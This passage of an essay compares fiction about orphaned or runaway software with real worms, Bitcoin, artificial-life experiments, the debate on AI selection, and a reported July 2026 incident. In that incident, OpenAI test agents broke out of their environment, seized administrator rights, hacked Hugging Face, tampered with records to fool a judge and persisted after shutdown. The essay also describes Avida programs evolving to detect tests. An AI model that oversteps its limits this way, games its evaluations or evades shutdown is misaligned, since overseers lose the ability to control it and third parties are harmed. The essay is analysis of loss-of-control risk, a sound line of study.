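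The Mailman communicates only in writing and takes a long time to reply. The warlocks wonder whether he is an extraterrestrial, but he is a program that can't imitate a person in live conversation, and answering slowly lets it pass for human with less computing power. Abbate recounts that Vinge himself once ended an anonymous online chat by claiming to be a personality simulator whose artificial nature would become obvious if it kept talking. She also notes that a lack of computing power slows the Mailman's growth. To beat it, the warlocks need access to the government's own computers, and the battle does enough damage to cause a worldwide depression. Even then, the program's core survives with Erythrina, who turns out to be an elderly former military programmer and is transferring her personality into it so that she can outlive her body.

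Conficker, a real worm, has lasted through neglect by computer owners. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had repaired the month before. Many owners had not installed the repair, and within a few months the worm was on millions of computers. It also switched off automatic updates, which made infected computers less likely to ever receive the repair.

Conficker's makers needed a way to send it instructions without using a fixed address that police could seize. Each infected computer generated a new list of 250 internet addresses every day and checked them for instructions. The makers could generate the same list, so they only needed to register one address on it. The Conficker Working Group, a coalition of companies and researchers, began registering or blocking the addresses first. The makers responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses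 a day and could also pass updates directly between infected computers. In spring 2009 they used the network to distribute spam software and a fake antivirus program, then seem to have abandoned it. Nobody has publicly established who they were.

The Conficker worm kept spreading without its makers. By one estimate, about half a million computers still had it in 2019, more than ten years after Microsoft issued the fix. It survived on old computers that people still used but no longer maintained, including some in hospital equipment. Infections fell as owners cleaned or replaced these computers, and no single action ended the worm. With no one sending it instructions, Conficker did little except copy itself, whereas Vinge's Mailman becomes more powerful during its years of neglect.

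### A dead founder's design

*Neuromancer* (1984) comes closest to *Daemon*'s premise because its plot follows from the plan of a woman who died long before the story begins. According to *Chapter 19* in LitCharts' study guide to the novel, Marie-France Tessier, of the Tessier-Ashpool family, commissioned two artificial intelligences and died before she could complete her vision. The university course notes *Neuromancer Discussion Questions & Issues* describe that vision as a hive mind in which the family would merge with both machines. The Turing police, who stop AIs from becoming too powerful, apparently would not allow it, and the machines remained cut off from each other. One machine, Wintermute, does the planning, while the other, Neuromancer, has the personality.

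By the time of the story, most of the family lie frozen in their home on a space station. Wintermute has a built-in need to join with Neuromancer, which it compares to a salmon's urge to swim upstream, and it cannot explain what the need is for. It hires a hacker, a bodyguard and several others to break the barrier between the two machines. They succeed, but the family takes no part in the merger, so only part of Marie-France's design outlives her.

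The plan also needs a great deal of improvisation. According to LitCharts, even Wintermute could not have predicted how quickly 3Jane, Marie-France's daughter, would become fond of Molly, the bodyguard who has broken into her home. Sobol, by comparison, predicts almost everyone. Gibson's version is easier to believe, because a plan that has to work decades after its author's death will involve people the author never knew. Wintermute's survival is also easier to explain, because a family corporation owns its hardware and corporations routinely outlive their founders. It doesn't have to hide or steal to keep running.

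Bitcoin has kept running since its founder left, with no corporation running it. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design in October 2008 and started the network the following January. Nakamoto stopped posting in public in December 2010 and told a correspondent the next spring about moving on to other things. Nobody has established who Nakamoto was or whether that person or group is still alive, so Bitcoin is an orphaned system. Unlike Sobol, Nakamoto handed the code over to other developers.

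Bitcoin keeps running because it pays strangers to run it. Miners use computers to compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared record, and the winner receives newly created bitcoins and the users' fees. The number of new bitcoins per block started at 50, halves roughly every four years, and has been 3.125 since April 2024, so fees will eventually have to cover most of the cost of mining. Cambridge researchers estimated in 2025 that Bitcoin used about 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, around half a percent of the world's consumption. If mining became unprofitable, miners could switch off their machines.

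Money has not been enough to keep Bitcoin working, however. In March 2013, two years after Nakamoto left, a new version of the main Bitcoin program accepted a block that the older version rejected, which split the network between two incompatible records of who owned what. Developers asked the operators of the largest mining groups to go back to the old version. The operators did so within hours, although this meant giving up the bitcoins they had earned on the other record. The software could not have made that decision, so Bitcoin survived its founder's departure partly because other people understood the code and were prepared to lose money to repair the network.

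### Who pays to keep a program running

A program needs working hardware, electricity, usually a connection, and someone to replace parts when they fail. Fiction often leaves this out. The Krell machine in *Forbidden Planet* apparently maintains itself, while Bradbury's house, more realistically, runs out of water. In "Kill Switch", Mulder finds the AI's trailer by looking for the line that somebody had to run to it.

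Copying protects a program against the loss of one computer, but it doesn't remove these costs, because every copy needs another computer that somebody has bought and plugged in. The PARC worms used Xerox's machines and electricity when nobody else wanted them. Conficker's victims paid for its power and then for its removal. Manchester City Council, in England, estimated that its 2009 infection cost about £1.5 million.

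A program that runs on other people's computers also has to limit how much computing power it uses. Morris's worm used so much processing time that administrators noticed it at once and removed it within days. Many people with Conficker on their computers could keep working, so they had less reason to look for it. The Mailman's slow replies are a fictional example of a program limiting its use in this way. This limit is a problem for stories in which a hidden program is also immensely powerful, because the computing that makes it powerful would show up on somebody's bill or screen.

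Ryan thought about this more than most writers. P-1 has taken over some 20,000 mainframes, but their combined memory is only 5,800 megabytes, less than many present-day phones have. The magazine *BYTE* complained in 1981 that no artificial intelligence could have run on such machines. P-1 also finds them inadequate. It sees power failures and people as its main threats, and tries to get into a military computer centre that can operate for long periods without outside supplies. When it learns of a new type of memory large enough to hold the whole program, it sends Burgess grant money to develop it. By then P-1 no longer relies entirely on theft and pays people to work for it, as the Daemon does with the money it takes from companies.

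Paying people is safer than stealing from them, but the program then depends on a steady income and on workers who don't quit. A large AI model would cost much more to run than a worm of a few kilobytes, because it needs expensive specialised processors. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that AI models were getting better at simplified versions of the tasks needed to copy themselves across the internet, but were unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions.

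## How fictional machines evolve once nobody tends them

In five well-known works of science fiction, unattended machines spread or change in ways their makers never planned. These are Philip K. Dick's stories "Second Variety" (1953) and "Autofac" (1955), Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964), James P. Hogan's novel *Code of the Lifemaker* (1983) and the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017). Only Lem and Hogan clearly describe evolution by natural selection, which requires more than copying, since a program that copies itself may survive for decades without changing. The distinction between natural selection and other kinds of spread or change is also central to a dispute about whether real AI systems will become selfish.

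### What counts as selection

In selection, variants that copy themselves more successfully become more common. This requires copying, variation that the copies inherit, and differences in copying success that depend on that variation. The biologist Richard Lewontin published an influential version of these conditions in 1970.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) uses a looser standard, replacing copying with "retention". Each new version only has to resemble an earlier one, whether someone copied, modified or imitated it. By this standard web browsers evolve, since Chrome kept what worked in earlier browsers and spread as users abandoned Internet Explorer.

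Growth, learning and redesign can all look like selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) separates three mechanisms in a mathematical model. In Darwinian evolution, each individual's inherited behaviour is fixed, and the population improves only because better-adapted individuals leave more offspring. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, individuals generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest of the three and Darwinian evolution is the slowest. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long when the best type starts out rare.

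For a story, a simple test is whether the machines would still change if nothing in the plot could learn or design.

### The five works

In "Second Variety", the United Nations side in a war with the Soviet Union has built small bladed robots called claws and left underground factories to make and improve them. The factories begin to produce robots that look like people. One model looks like a wounded soldier and another like a small boy with a teddy bear, and both get into Russian bunkers because the soldiers pity them. An American major learns too late that Tasso, a woman he trusted, is also a robot.

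In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety", the killer robots called claws come in different models, and the factories that build them keep their plans from one batch to the next. But claws don't reproduce. The factories decide what to build, so this is redesign rather than evolution, although Hendrycks's looser definition of evolution might include it. Selection may be starting at the end of the story, when the major realises that Tasso's model had made a bomb to destroy the other models. If the losing models' factories stopped producing, the winning models would become more common without anyone choosing them.

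In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac", automatic factories keep using up raw materials to supply the survivors of a war, who would rather make things for themselves. The survivors trick two factories into fighting over tungsten. They later discover that a damaged factory is firing capsules into the air, each containing tiny machines that start to build another factory. The factories multiply without evolving, because each new one inherits a complete plan and Dick mentions no differences between the plans. A capsule that lands near ore will do better than one that lands in a lake, but its descendants won't inherit that luck.

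*Horizon Zero Dawn* has two orphaned systems, one that destroys life and one that restores it. In the 2060s, military robots that build more of themselves and use living things as fuel stop obeying the company that made them. Scientists led by Elisabet Sobeck can't stop the robots in time, so they build GAIA, an AI that will shut the robots down after everyone is dead and then bring life back to the planet. GAIA works for centuries without supervision, and new humans eventually live in the world it has made. Neither system evolves by selection, since the robots multiply from fixed designs and GAIA carries out Sobeck's plan.

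The game's machines become more dangerous over the years because human tribes hunt them. HEPHAESTUS, a part of GAIA that has broken away, detects the losses and redesigns the machines it builds to be more dangerous. A player could easily mistake this for natural selection, in which slightly fiercer machines would have had to survive the hunters and leave more offspring.

Lem's novel meets all three conditions. The crew of the spaceship *Invincible* lands on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to a sister ship. They find clouds of tiny metal insects, harmless in small numbers, which can together produce a magnetic field strong enough to erase a person's memory. A scientist on board hypothesizes that an alien ship landed there millions of years ago, and that its machines outlived its crew and went on reproducing. Under this hypothesis, the machines came to differ in size, structure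 and need for energy, and passed these traits on to the machines they built. The insects won because they needed little energy and could fight as a group, while the larger and more intelligent machines died out.

In James P. Hogan's novel *Code of the Lifemaker*, the variation comes from damaged software. Aliens send out robotic factories about a million years before the main story, and radiation from a supernova corrupts the programs of one of them. That factory lands on Saturn's moon Titan and starts to build robots from the corrupted instructions. Most of the errors are harmful, but some help a robot get materials or have more copies made. The robots inherit these changes and compete for parts. Later, a new robot needs instructions from two parents, which mixes the variants further. By the time humans arrive, the robots have towns and a religion about the being who made them.

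How the machines evolve also affects what people in the story could do. If a single factory or AI redesigns the machines, someone could capture it and change the designs, but Lem's crew has no such target.

### A worked example

Suppose that one variant of a self-copying program grows by 10% a day and another by 8%, and that the faster one starts as 1% of the total. Its odds, meaning the number of fast copies per slow copy, are 1/99. They grow each day by a factor of 1.10/1.08, or about 1.0185. The faster variant makes up half the total when the odds reach 1:

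(1/99) × (1.10/1.08)^*n* = 1

*n* = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.08) ≈ 4.595 / 0.01835 ≈ 250 days

After another 250 days it makes up 99%. Nobody has to prefer the faster variant or even know that there are two.

This assumes a constant environment. In Lo and Zhao's model, one of two actions succeeds in each generation, and everyone who chose the other has no offspring. A lineage whose members all take the likelier action eventually dies out. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run divides its members in proportion to the chances. If one action succeeds 70% of the time, 70% of the members should take it. For a lineage in which a fraction *f* takes an action that succeeds with probability *p*, the average growth lost per generation is

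*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

If *p* = 0.7 and the split is even (*f* = 0.5), the loss is about 0.082. A lineage with the 70:30 split that started at 1% of the population would typically take 56 generations to catch up with an evenly split one. Dick's capsules would be vulnerable for the same reason, because a hazard that destroyed one would probably destroy them all.

Limited hardware would interrupt the first example long before day 250. Without that limit, the slower variant would have grown by a factor of about 227 million by then, and a starting population of 10,000 copies would have become about 4.5 trillion, far more than the number of computers in the world. If there were a billion computers and each held one copy, the variants would fill them after about 148 days, when the faster one would make up only 13% of the copies. The shares would then stay fixed if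 every copy kept its computer, but the faster variant would continue to gain if owners kept wiping computers and both variants kept spreading back onto them.

Selection also needs new variants. Both programs existed at the start, and once the slower one is gone, exact copying will never produce a third. Digital copying is very reliable, and a random change to an ordinary program usually breaks it. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich cite most computer viruses as an example of things that reproduce at different rates but have no source of variation. New versions of a virus usually come from programmers.

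### Parasites in Tierra, and a failed test in Avida

Tom Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, deliberately added the missing variation. His Tierra system, which he first ran in January 1990, was a simulated computer with self-copying programs in its memory. Ray started with one program of 80 instructions. Tierra occasionally flipped a bit or miscopied an instruction, and Ray had designed its simple programming language so that such errors were not always fatal. When the memory filled up, a "reaper" mainly removed the oldest programs and those that made many errors. Ray set the programs no task, so a program became common if it copied itself quickly and avoided the reaper.

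Shorter programs soon spread, since they took less time to copy. Then parasites of only 45 instructions appeared. They had lost the code for copying and used a neighbouring program's instead, so their numbers fell when hosts became scarce. Resistant hosts spread next, followed by hyperparasites. When a parasite tried to use a hyperparasite's code, the hyperparasite took over the parasite's processing time and used it to copy itself. Programs that could reproduce only in groups appeared later, as did cheats that exploited them.

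Ray had written only the first program, so Tierra shows that code can come to exploit other code without intelligence or a designer who wants it to. But Ray had also provided the errors, a language that tolerated them, and the turnover of programs, and ordinary networks offer much less of these. The programs couldn't escape, because their instructions only worked on the simulated computer. Ray's runs also eventually stopped producing new complexity.

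Avida, which researchers at Caltech began in 1993, lets the experimenter reward particular behaviour. In a 2003 experiment by Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues, the programs' abilities depended heavily on what people had chosen to reward. The researchers gave programs extra processing time for performing logical operations. The most difficult operation, a comparison called EQU, evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only EQU did.

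Ofria had less success when he tried to stop mutations from making programs copy themselves faster. He had the system test each mutant in isolation and remove it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying when they received them. Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, but programs then evolved that used their faster methods only at random, so some passed the test.

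### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI systems of the future will probably be selfish. By this he means that they will behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of people, not that they will have selfish feelings. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and counts as selfish even an AI that helps people develop systems that are more intelligent but less well understood.

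He first argues that AI development meets the three conditions. Companies and armies will want different systems for different purposes, which gives variation. Developers build on earlier models and imitate successful ones, which gives retention. Some systems will spread further than others because they are more useful, or only appear to be.

The next step in the argument is that competition will weaken human control. A company that checks every decision will be slower than one that doesn't, so firms will gradually hand more decisions to their AIs. In Hendrycks's example, one firm tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options and will sometimes do better, so other firms copy it or lose business. Deception and resistance to shutdown could spread in the same way, even if some developers build safe systems. Because software can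 be changed in seconds, many generations of AIs could pass before regulators responded.

Hendrycks describes his story as speculative and proposes countermeasures, including limits on what AIs may do and institutions that reward cooperation. His argument is weakest where it moves from AIs being useful to AIs being selfish. Tierra's programs could become common only by copying themselves, while a commercial AI spreads because customers and developers want it.

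### Who does the selecting

Boudry and Friederich make this their main objection. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and it has produced many obedient and gentle dogs. They accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of selection to show that it will occur, then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. GPT-5 came from people deciding what to build and release, not from GPT-4 competing in the wild. Those people have reasons to reject a system that shows signs of seeking power.

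Competition doesn't necessarily favour danger either. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish accidents. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and its developers understand less about how it works. They also warn that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI weapons as people have bred fighting dogs.

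Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, which they call "going feral". If AIs started copying themselves with variation and without supervision, and competing for computing power, selection could make them selfish and hard to remove. Even then, Boudry and Friederich think a very intelligent AI might plan its own successors, as HEPHAESTUS does, and leave little to blind selection.

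In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels were more worried. The abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry found the distinction useful but thought they had exaggerated how close ecosystem scenarios were. Developers do use cycles of variation and selection to improve prompts and models, but Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people define the benchmarks and decide what survives at each stage.

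Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can also go wrong. Breeders can only test how a complex AI behaves, and tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Ofria's experience supports them, because he controlled which programs could reproduce and they still evolved to pass his test without having the property he wanted. It also weakens Boudry and Friederich's claim that an AI would already have to be selfish to hide its motives from its breeders, since Avida's programs passed the test with no motives to hide. But these were tiny programs that mutated over many generations, and a company releases far fewer generations of a large model.

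Lo and Zhao reach a similar result in theory. If the evaluation rewards the wrong thing, testing more variants brings a system to the wrong behaviour faster, while its measured performance keeps improving. Selection on real outcomes can correct the population, but perhaps slowly.

Developers may also stop making the effort to evaluate AIs. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models people who can put effort into evaluating AIs and favour the ones that help humans. If everyone shares the benefits equally, people who leave the work to others do better, and evaluation may die out. This is a reason to doubt that people will keep selecting helpful AIs by default, though laws can require companies to pay for checks, as they do in aviation.

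The two sides disagree most about timing. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI models copied themselves without an explicit instruction, and others in which models broke into computers to do so. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but say it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Copying alone would produce growth like that in Dick's "Autofac". For selection, the copies would also have to differ in ways that their own copies inherited, and keep finding expensive hardware. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to directly measure this capacity to evolve, because a model's general ability doesn't show whether the system around it meets the conditions.

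## Who is in control in these stories, and how that compares with real systems

Most fictional machines get their aims from someone, though Lem's metal insects do not. In *Daemon*, the system obeys its dead maker, who has in effect passed on his control. HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the defence computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) follow their instructions, with results that nobody wanted. Skynet in the *Terminator* films acquires an aim of its own. People struggle to switch off all four machines, but for different reasons, and each plot implies a different remedy.

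### Obeying a dead maker

Attempts to switch off the Daemon fail because it has no central computer and because companies that resist lose their data. Sobol's death makes it even harder to stop. If he were alive, the police could arrest him, a court could order him to withdraw his instructions, or someone might persuade him to.

A will raises a milder version of this problem, because it depends on living executors, who can refuse to act, and on courts, which can overrule it. The Daemon's recruits are its closest equivalent to executors, and it can have them killed. Better programming would not help, since the program already does what its maker wanted. The remedy in the plot is political, in that a living person has to gain authority over the system. Sobol's avatar offers roughly that at the end of *Freedom™*.

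*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists a deliberate human decision to release highly autonomous AI systems as one way to lose control. A developer who also destroyed the means of recalling such a system would be close to Sobol's position. Rules about who may release which systems would have to prevent the release, because punishing the developer afterward would not bring the system back.

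### Following instructions to the wrong end

In *Colossus*, Charles Forbin designs a computer to control the American nuclear arsenal and prevent war. In the 1970 film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, he seals it inside a mountain with its own power supply and a lethal barrier of radiation, because a deterrent that an enemy could tamper with would be useless. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the connection, each computer launches a missile. After the governments restore the connection, Colossus intercepts one missile, but the other destroys a Soviet oil complex and a nearby town.

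Forbin's colleagues then try to disarm the missiles during routine maintenance. Colossus notices and detonates two of them in their silos. The designers deliberately left out an off switch, and the computer punishes every attempt to add one. At the end, it announces, truthfully, that it was built to prevent war and has done so. It plainly means to rule the world, but it doesn't need a new aim to want that. Governments start wars, so a machine ordered to prevent war has a reason to take power from them.

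HAL is harder to classify. It reports a fault that the two waking astronauts, Bowman and Poole, cannot find. They go into a pod where HAL can't hear them to discuss disconnecting it, but it reads their lips through the window. It then kills Poole and three hibernating scientists, and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. The film hardly explains why, though a recorded briefing reveals that HAL alone among the waking crew knew the purpose of the mission. In the usual explanation, which comes from Arthur C. Clarke's novels, HAL's designers had built it to report information accurately, and officials then ordered it to hide that purpose from the crew. With the crew dead, it would no longer have to deceive anyone.

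The crew can't switch HAL off at first because it also controls the doors, life support and cameras. Bowman shuts it down after getting in through an emergency airlock and pulling out its memory modules by hand. The two stories imply fairly practical remedies, such as checking orders for contradictions, stating what must not be sacrificed to the goal, and keeping a manual control that the machine can't block.

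### Acquiring an aim

In the first *Terminator* film (1984), a soldier from the future explains Skynet in a few lines. He says that the military trusted a new defence network to run everything, and that it came to see all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side." Skynet is much like Colossus in this account, a machine that was ordered to fight threats and defined them too broadly.

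*Terminator 2* (1991) makes the new aim much clearer. Skynet learns quickly once it is in charge of the bombers and missiles, and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997. When its panicking operators try to shut it down, it starts the war by firing missiles at Russia, because the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in America. In *Terminator 3* (2003) the obstacle to shutting it down is more ordinary, because Skynet is software spread across computers all over the world, with no core that anyone could destroy.

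If a machine can develop a wish to survive without being instructed to, writing better instructions may not be enough. The films' solution is to prevent anyone from building it. In *Terminator 2*, the heroes destroy the laboratory and chips that would have led to Skynet, but in the next film it turns out that they only postponed the war. This solution fails if anyone builds the machine later.

### What researchers mean by loss of control

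The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review for governments published in February 2026, defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Colossus and Skynet meet this definition, but a chatbot that ignores an instruction or threatens a user does not. HAL is a borderline case because Bowman disconnects it, but only after it has killed four people. Whether the Daemon qualifies depends on whether its dead creator can still be said to control it.

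Three conditions would have to hold for people to lose control of a real AI system. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The relevant abilities include deception, long-term planning, evading oversight and making copies of itself. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. Stories tend to skip this last condition by giving the system control of nuclear weapons near the start, so the audience sees little of the decisions that made the disaster possible.

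The harmful tendency could come from a person who designs or instructs an AI to undermine control, as Sobol does. Researchers worry more about *misalignment*, meaning that a system tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intended. One cause is *goal misspecification*, in which the stated goal is a poor substitute for the real one, as with Colossus. Another is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns the wrong goal from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location. This is about the closest parallel to Skynet in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the agent did not have to become self-aware to behave this way.

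The definition covers only severe cases, and the discussion accompanying it is mainly about *active* loss of control, in which a system works against the people overseeing it. In *passive* loss of control, people rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer run things without it, which is closer to what Suarez said he feared from ordinary bots. Other researchers use graded definitions. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the severe definition but treats "extremely costly" and "impossible" as separate cases, because emergency planning would be very different if people could still recover the system.

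Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. According to the February 2026 report, existing systems posed no immediate risk of this kind of loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks and could not operate independently for long enough. Five months later, OpenAI's agents put that judgment to a difficult test.

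### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. The models ran as agents, which can run programs and carry out many steps by themselves. OpenAI placed each agent in a separate environment and gave it a target with a known flaw. It ran the agents without some of the safeguards in its public products so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they installed software from a shared internal store.

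According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May, when an agent in training couldn't find a file and left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. By late June, agents had gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' traffic then crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI replaced the store, blocked the routes it had discovered and resumed testing on 7 July.

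The next day, the agents found another way to leave messages and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts belonging to customers of other companies.

Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

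Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not produce the required result. OpenAI's figures show a fairly clear connection between these tasks and what agents discussed on the board. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet 93% of the tasks discussed came from this group. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the secret code that counted as proof of success. They could have submitted it and received full marks, because OpenAI had not installed an automated judge to check how they had obtained it. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that such a judge would check their records.

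Much of what the agents did next was meant to fool a judge that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on stealing answers as a motive. The two motives overlapped. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scoring and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. These numbers are rough, since the labels were assigned by GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators had no time to check them closely. They could not rule out that the model had misled them, though they didn't catch it doing so.

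### How the incident compares with the stories

Skynet's war begins when it becomes self-aware, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the dangerous abilities by what a system does, without assuming anything about consciousness. The July incident raised the narrower question of whether the agents could recognise that they were breaking the rules. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI had not known it was hacking and was just completing a task. The agents' records, which the investigators described a month later, contradict the claim that it had not known. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assignment. One noted this and carried on anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

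The agents showed little sign of hostility. They wrote about scores, deadlines and helping their "peers", and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the group. They tampered with their records to fool the automated judge, but the investigators found only rare, weak reasoning about hiding from people. One agent asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another objected that this would be manipulating a person. Both were using a computer that agents had hacked. A few agents considered alerting a human to what was going on, but none did. Someone reading only the attack logs at Hugging Face could easily have assumed malice, and the company called in the police.

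*A single moment of escape* is even harder to find. The agents spent two months finding ways around obstacles, and people at OpenAI noticed parts of this in May, June and early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. Before the incident, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, had predicted something similar. Its *Q&A* (2026) contrasted the overnight disaster of Hollywood films with a loss of control that comes "gradually, and then suddenly", a phrase from Hemingway. The sudden part came on 11 July, when an agent confirmed a way to read files at Hugging Face and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours.

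No single person in the OpenAI case resembled Sobol, Forbin or the generals who trusted Skynet. The people who wrote the test had accidentally included impossible tasks. OpenAI let some agents run for days, gave them a shared store, and had sometimes rewarded cheating in training without realising it. The staff on call in June let the test continue. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. These events would be hard to dramatise because most of the decisions were compromises that looked reasonable, made by people who didn't know about the other decisions.

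The clearest difference from the stories is that OpenAI could switch the models off. It was present throughout and was running them itself, but it was slow to understand what they were doing. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to look more closely at its tests. On 20 July it connected the tests with the attack and began shutting them down, and no agent retaliated.

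Stopping everything still took more than one command. Responders disabled 311 message repositories and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI reported that the research model's whole family had been shut down by 23 July, then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. Erasing the first message board in early July had not solved the problem, because the research model had been in training while the board existed and its agents soon built another. Some of the agents' work also outlasted the agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Unlike Sobol's program, these leftovers did nothing by themselves, but a later agent could use them to continue a stopped agent's work.

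### Two readings of the incident

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. On this reading, the incident bears out the stories' central worry, because the software went on doing something harmful after its makers had set limits on it, recognised that it was outside those limits, and attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. The incident also weakens the February judgment about long tasks, since many agents ran for days, divided up the work and passed their notes to successors before their own runs ended.

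On the Hungarian science site Qubit, *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* ("The judge who wasn't even there") gives the other reading. It finds human design errors in the records, along with models trained to be overzealous and a false belief that spread among them. It admits that the incident first sounds like the opening of a science-fiction novel, but it finds no evidence of a machine conspiracy. OpenAI similarly describes an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between the models. In its follow-up tests, the models' tendency to break into outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products.

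That result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI and doesn't mean the incident was just an accident. The company also found that forbidden probing had become more common during one of the research model's training runs because it sometimes earned a reward. Correcting the impossible tasks would have removed the situation that led to the July attack, but not the model's tendency to probe where it was forbidden to.

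The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they refer to different stories. The incident doesn't support the idea of a rebellion like Skynet's, but it resembles *Colossus*, in which a computer also does terrible things in pursuit of a goal that people gave it, and the fault also lies in the design. The incident was not a full loss of control by the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The agents were outside anyone's effective control for days, but OpenAI regained control at a cost that a large company could bear.

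The July records can't establish whether it could do so again with more capable models. Under the agreement with OpenAI, the investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

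## What engineers and officials took from these stories

Few officials or engineers have said publicly that a story about runaway software changed what they did. The best-documented case is *WarGames* (1983), which led Ronald Reagan to ask his top general about computer break-ins. In the other cases, the evidence is usually a single remark, and sometimes no evidence comes from the person concerned.

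### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

In *WarGames*, teenager David Lightman searches for new computer games by telephone and unknowingly connects to a military computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command. Everyone believes that Stephen Falken, who wrote its war simulations, is dead. Lightman gets in by studying Falken's life and guessing the password he left behind, the name of his dead son. The program then tries to finish the game with real missiles. Falken turns out to be alive under another name, but by then nobody can order the program to stop. It stops only after playing enough games to learn that nobody wins a nuclear war.

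Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The Reagan Library's list of his screenings and the White House's *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983) both record the viewing. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, the screenwriter Lawrence Lasker recalls arranging the screening through Nancy Reagan, because the Reagans used to come to his parents' dinner parties. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room, remembers a silence at the end, which Nancy Reagan broke by asking whether this could really happen.

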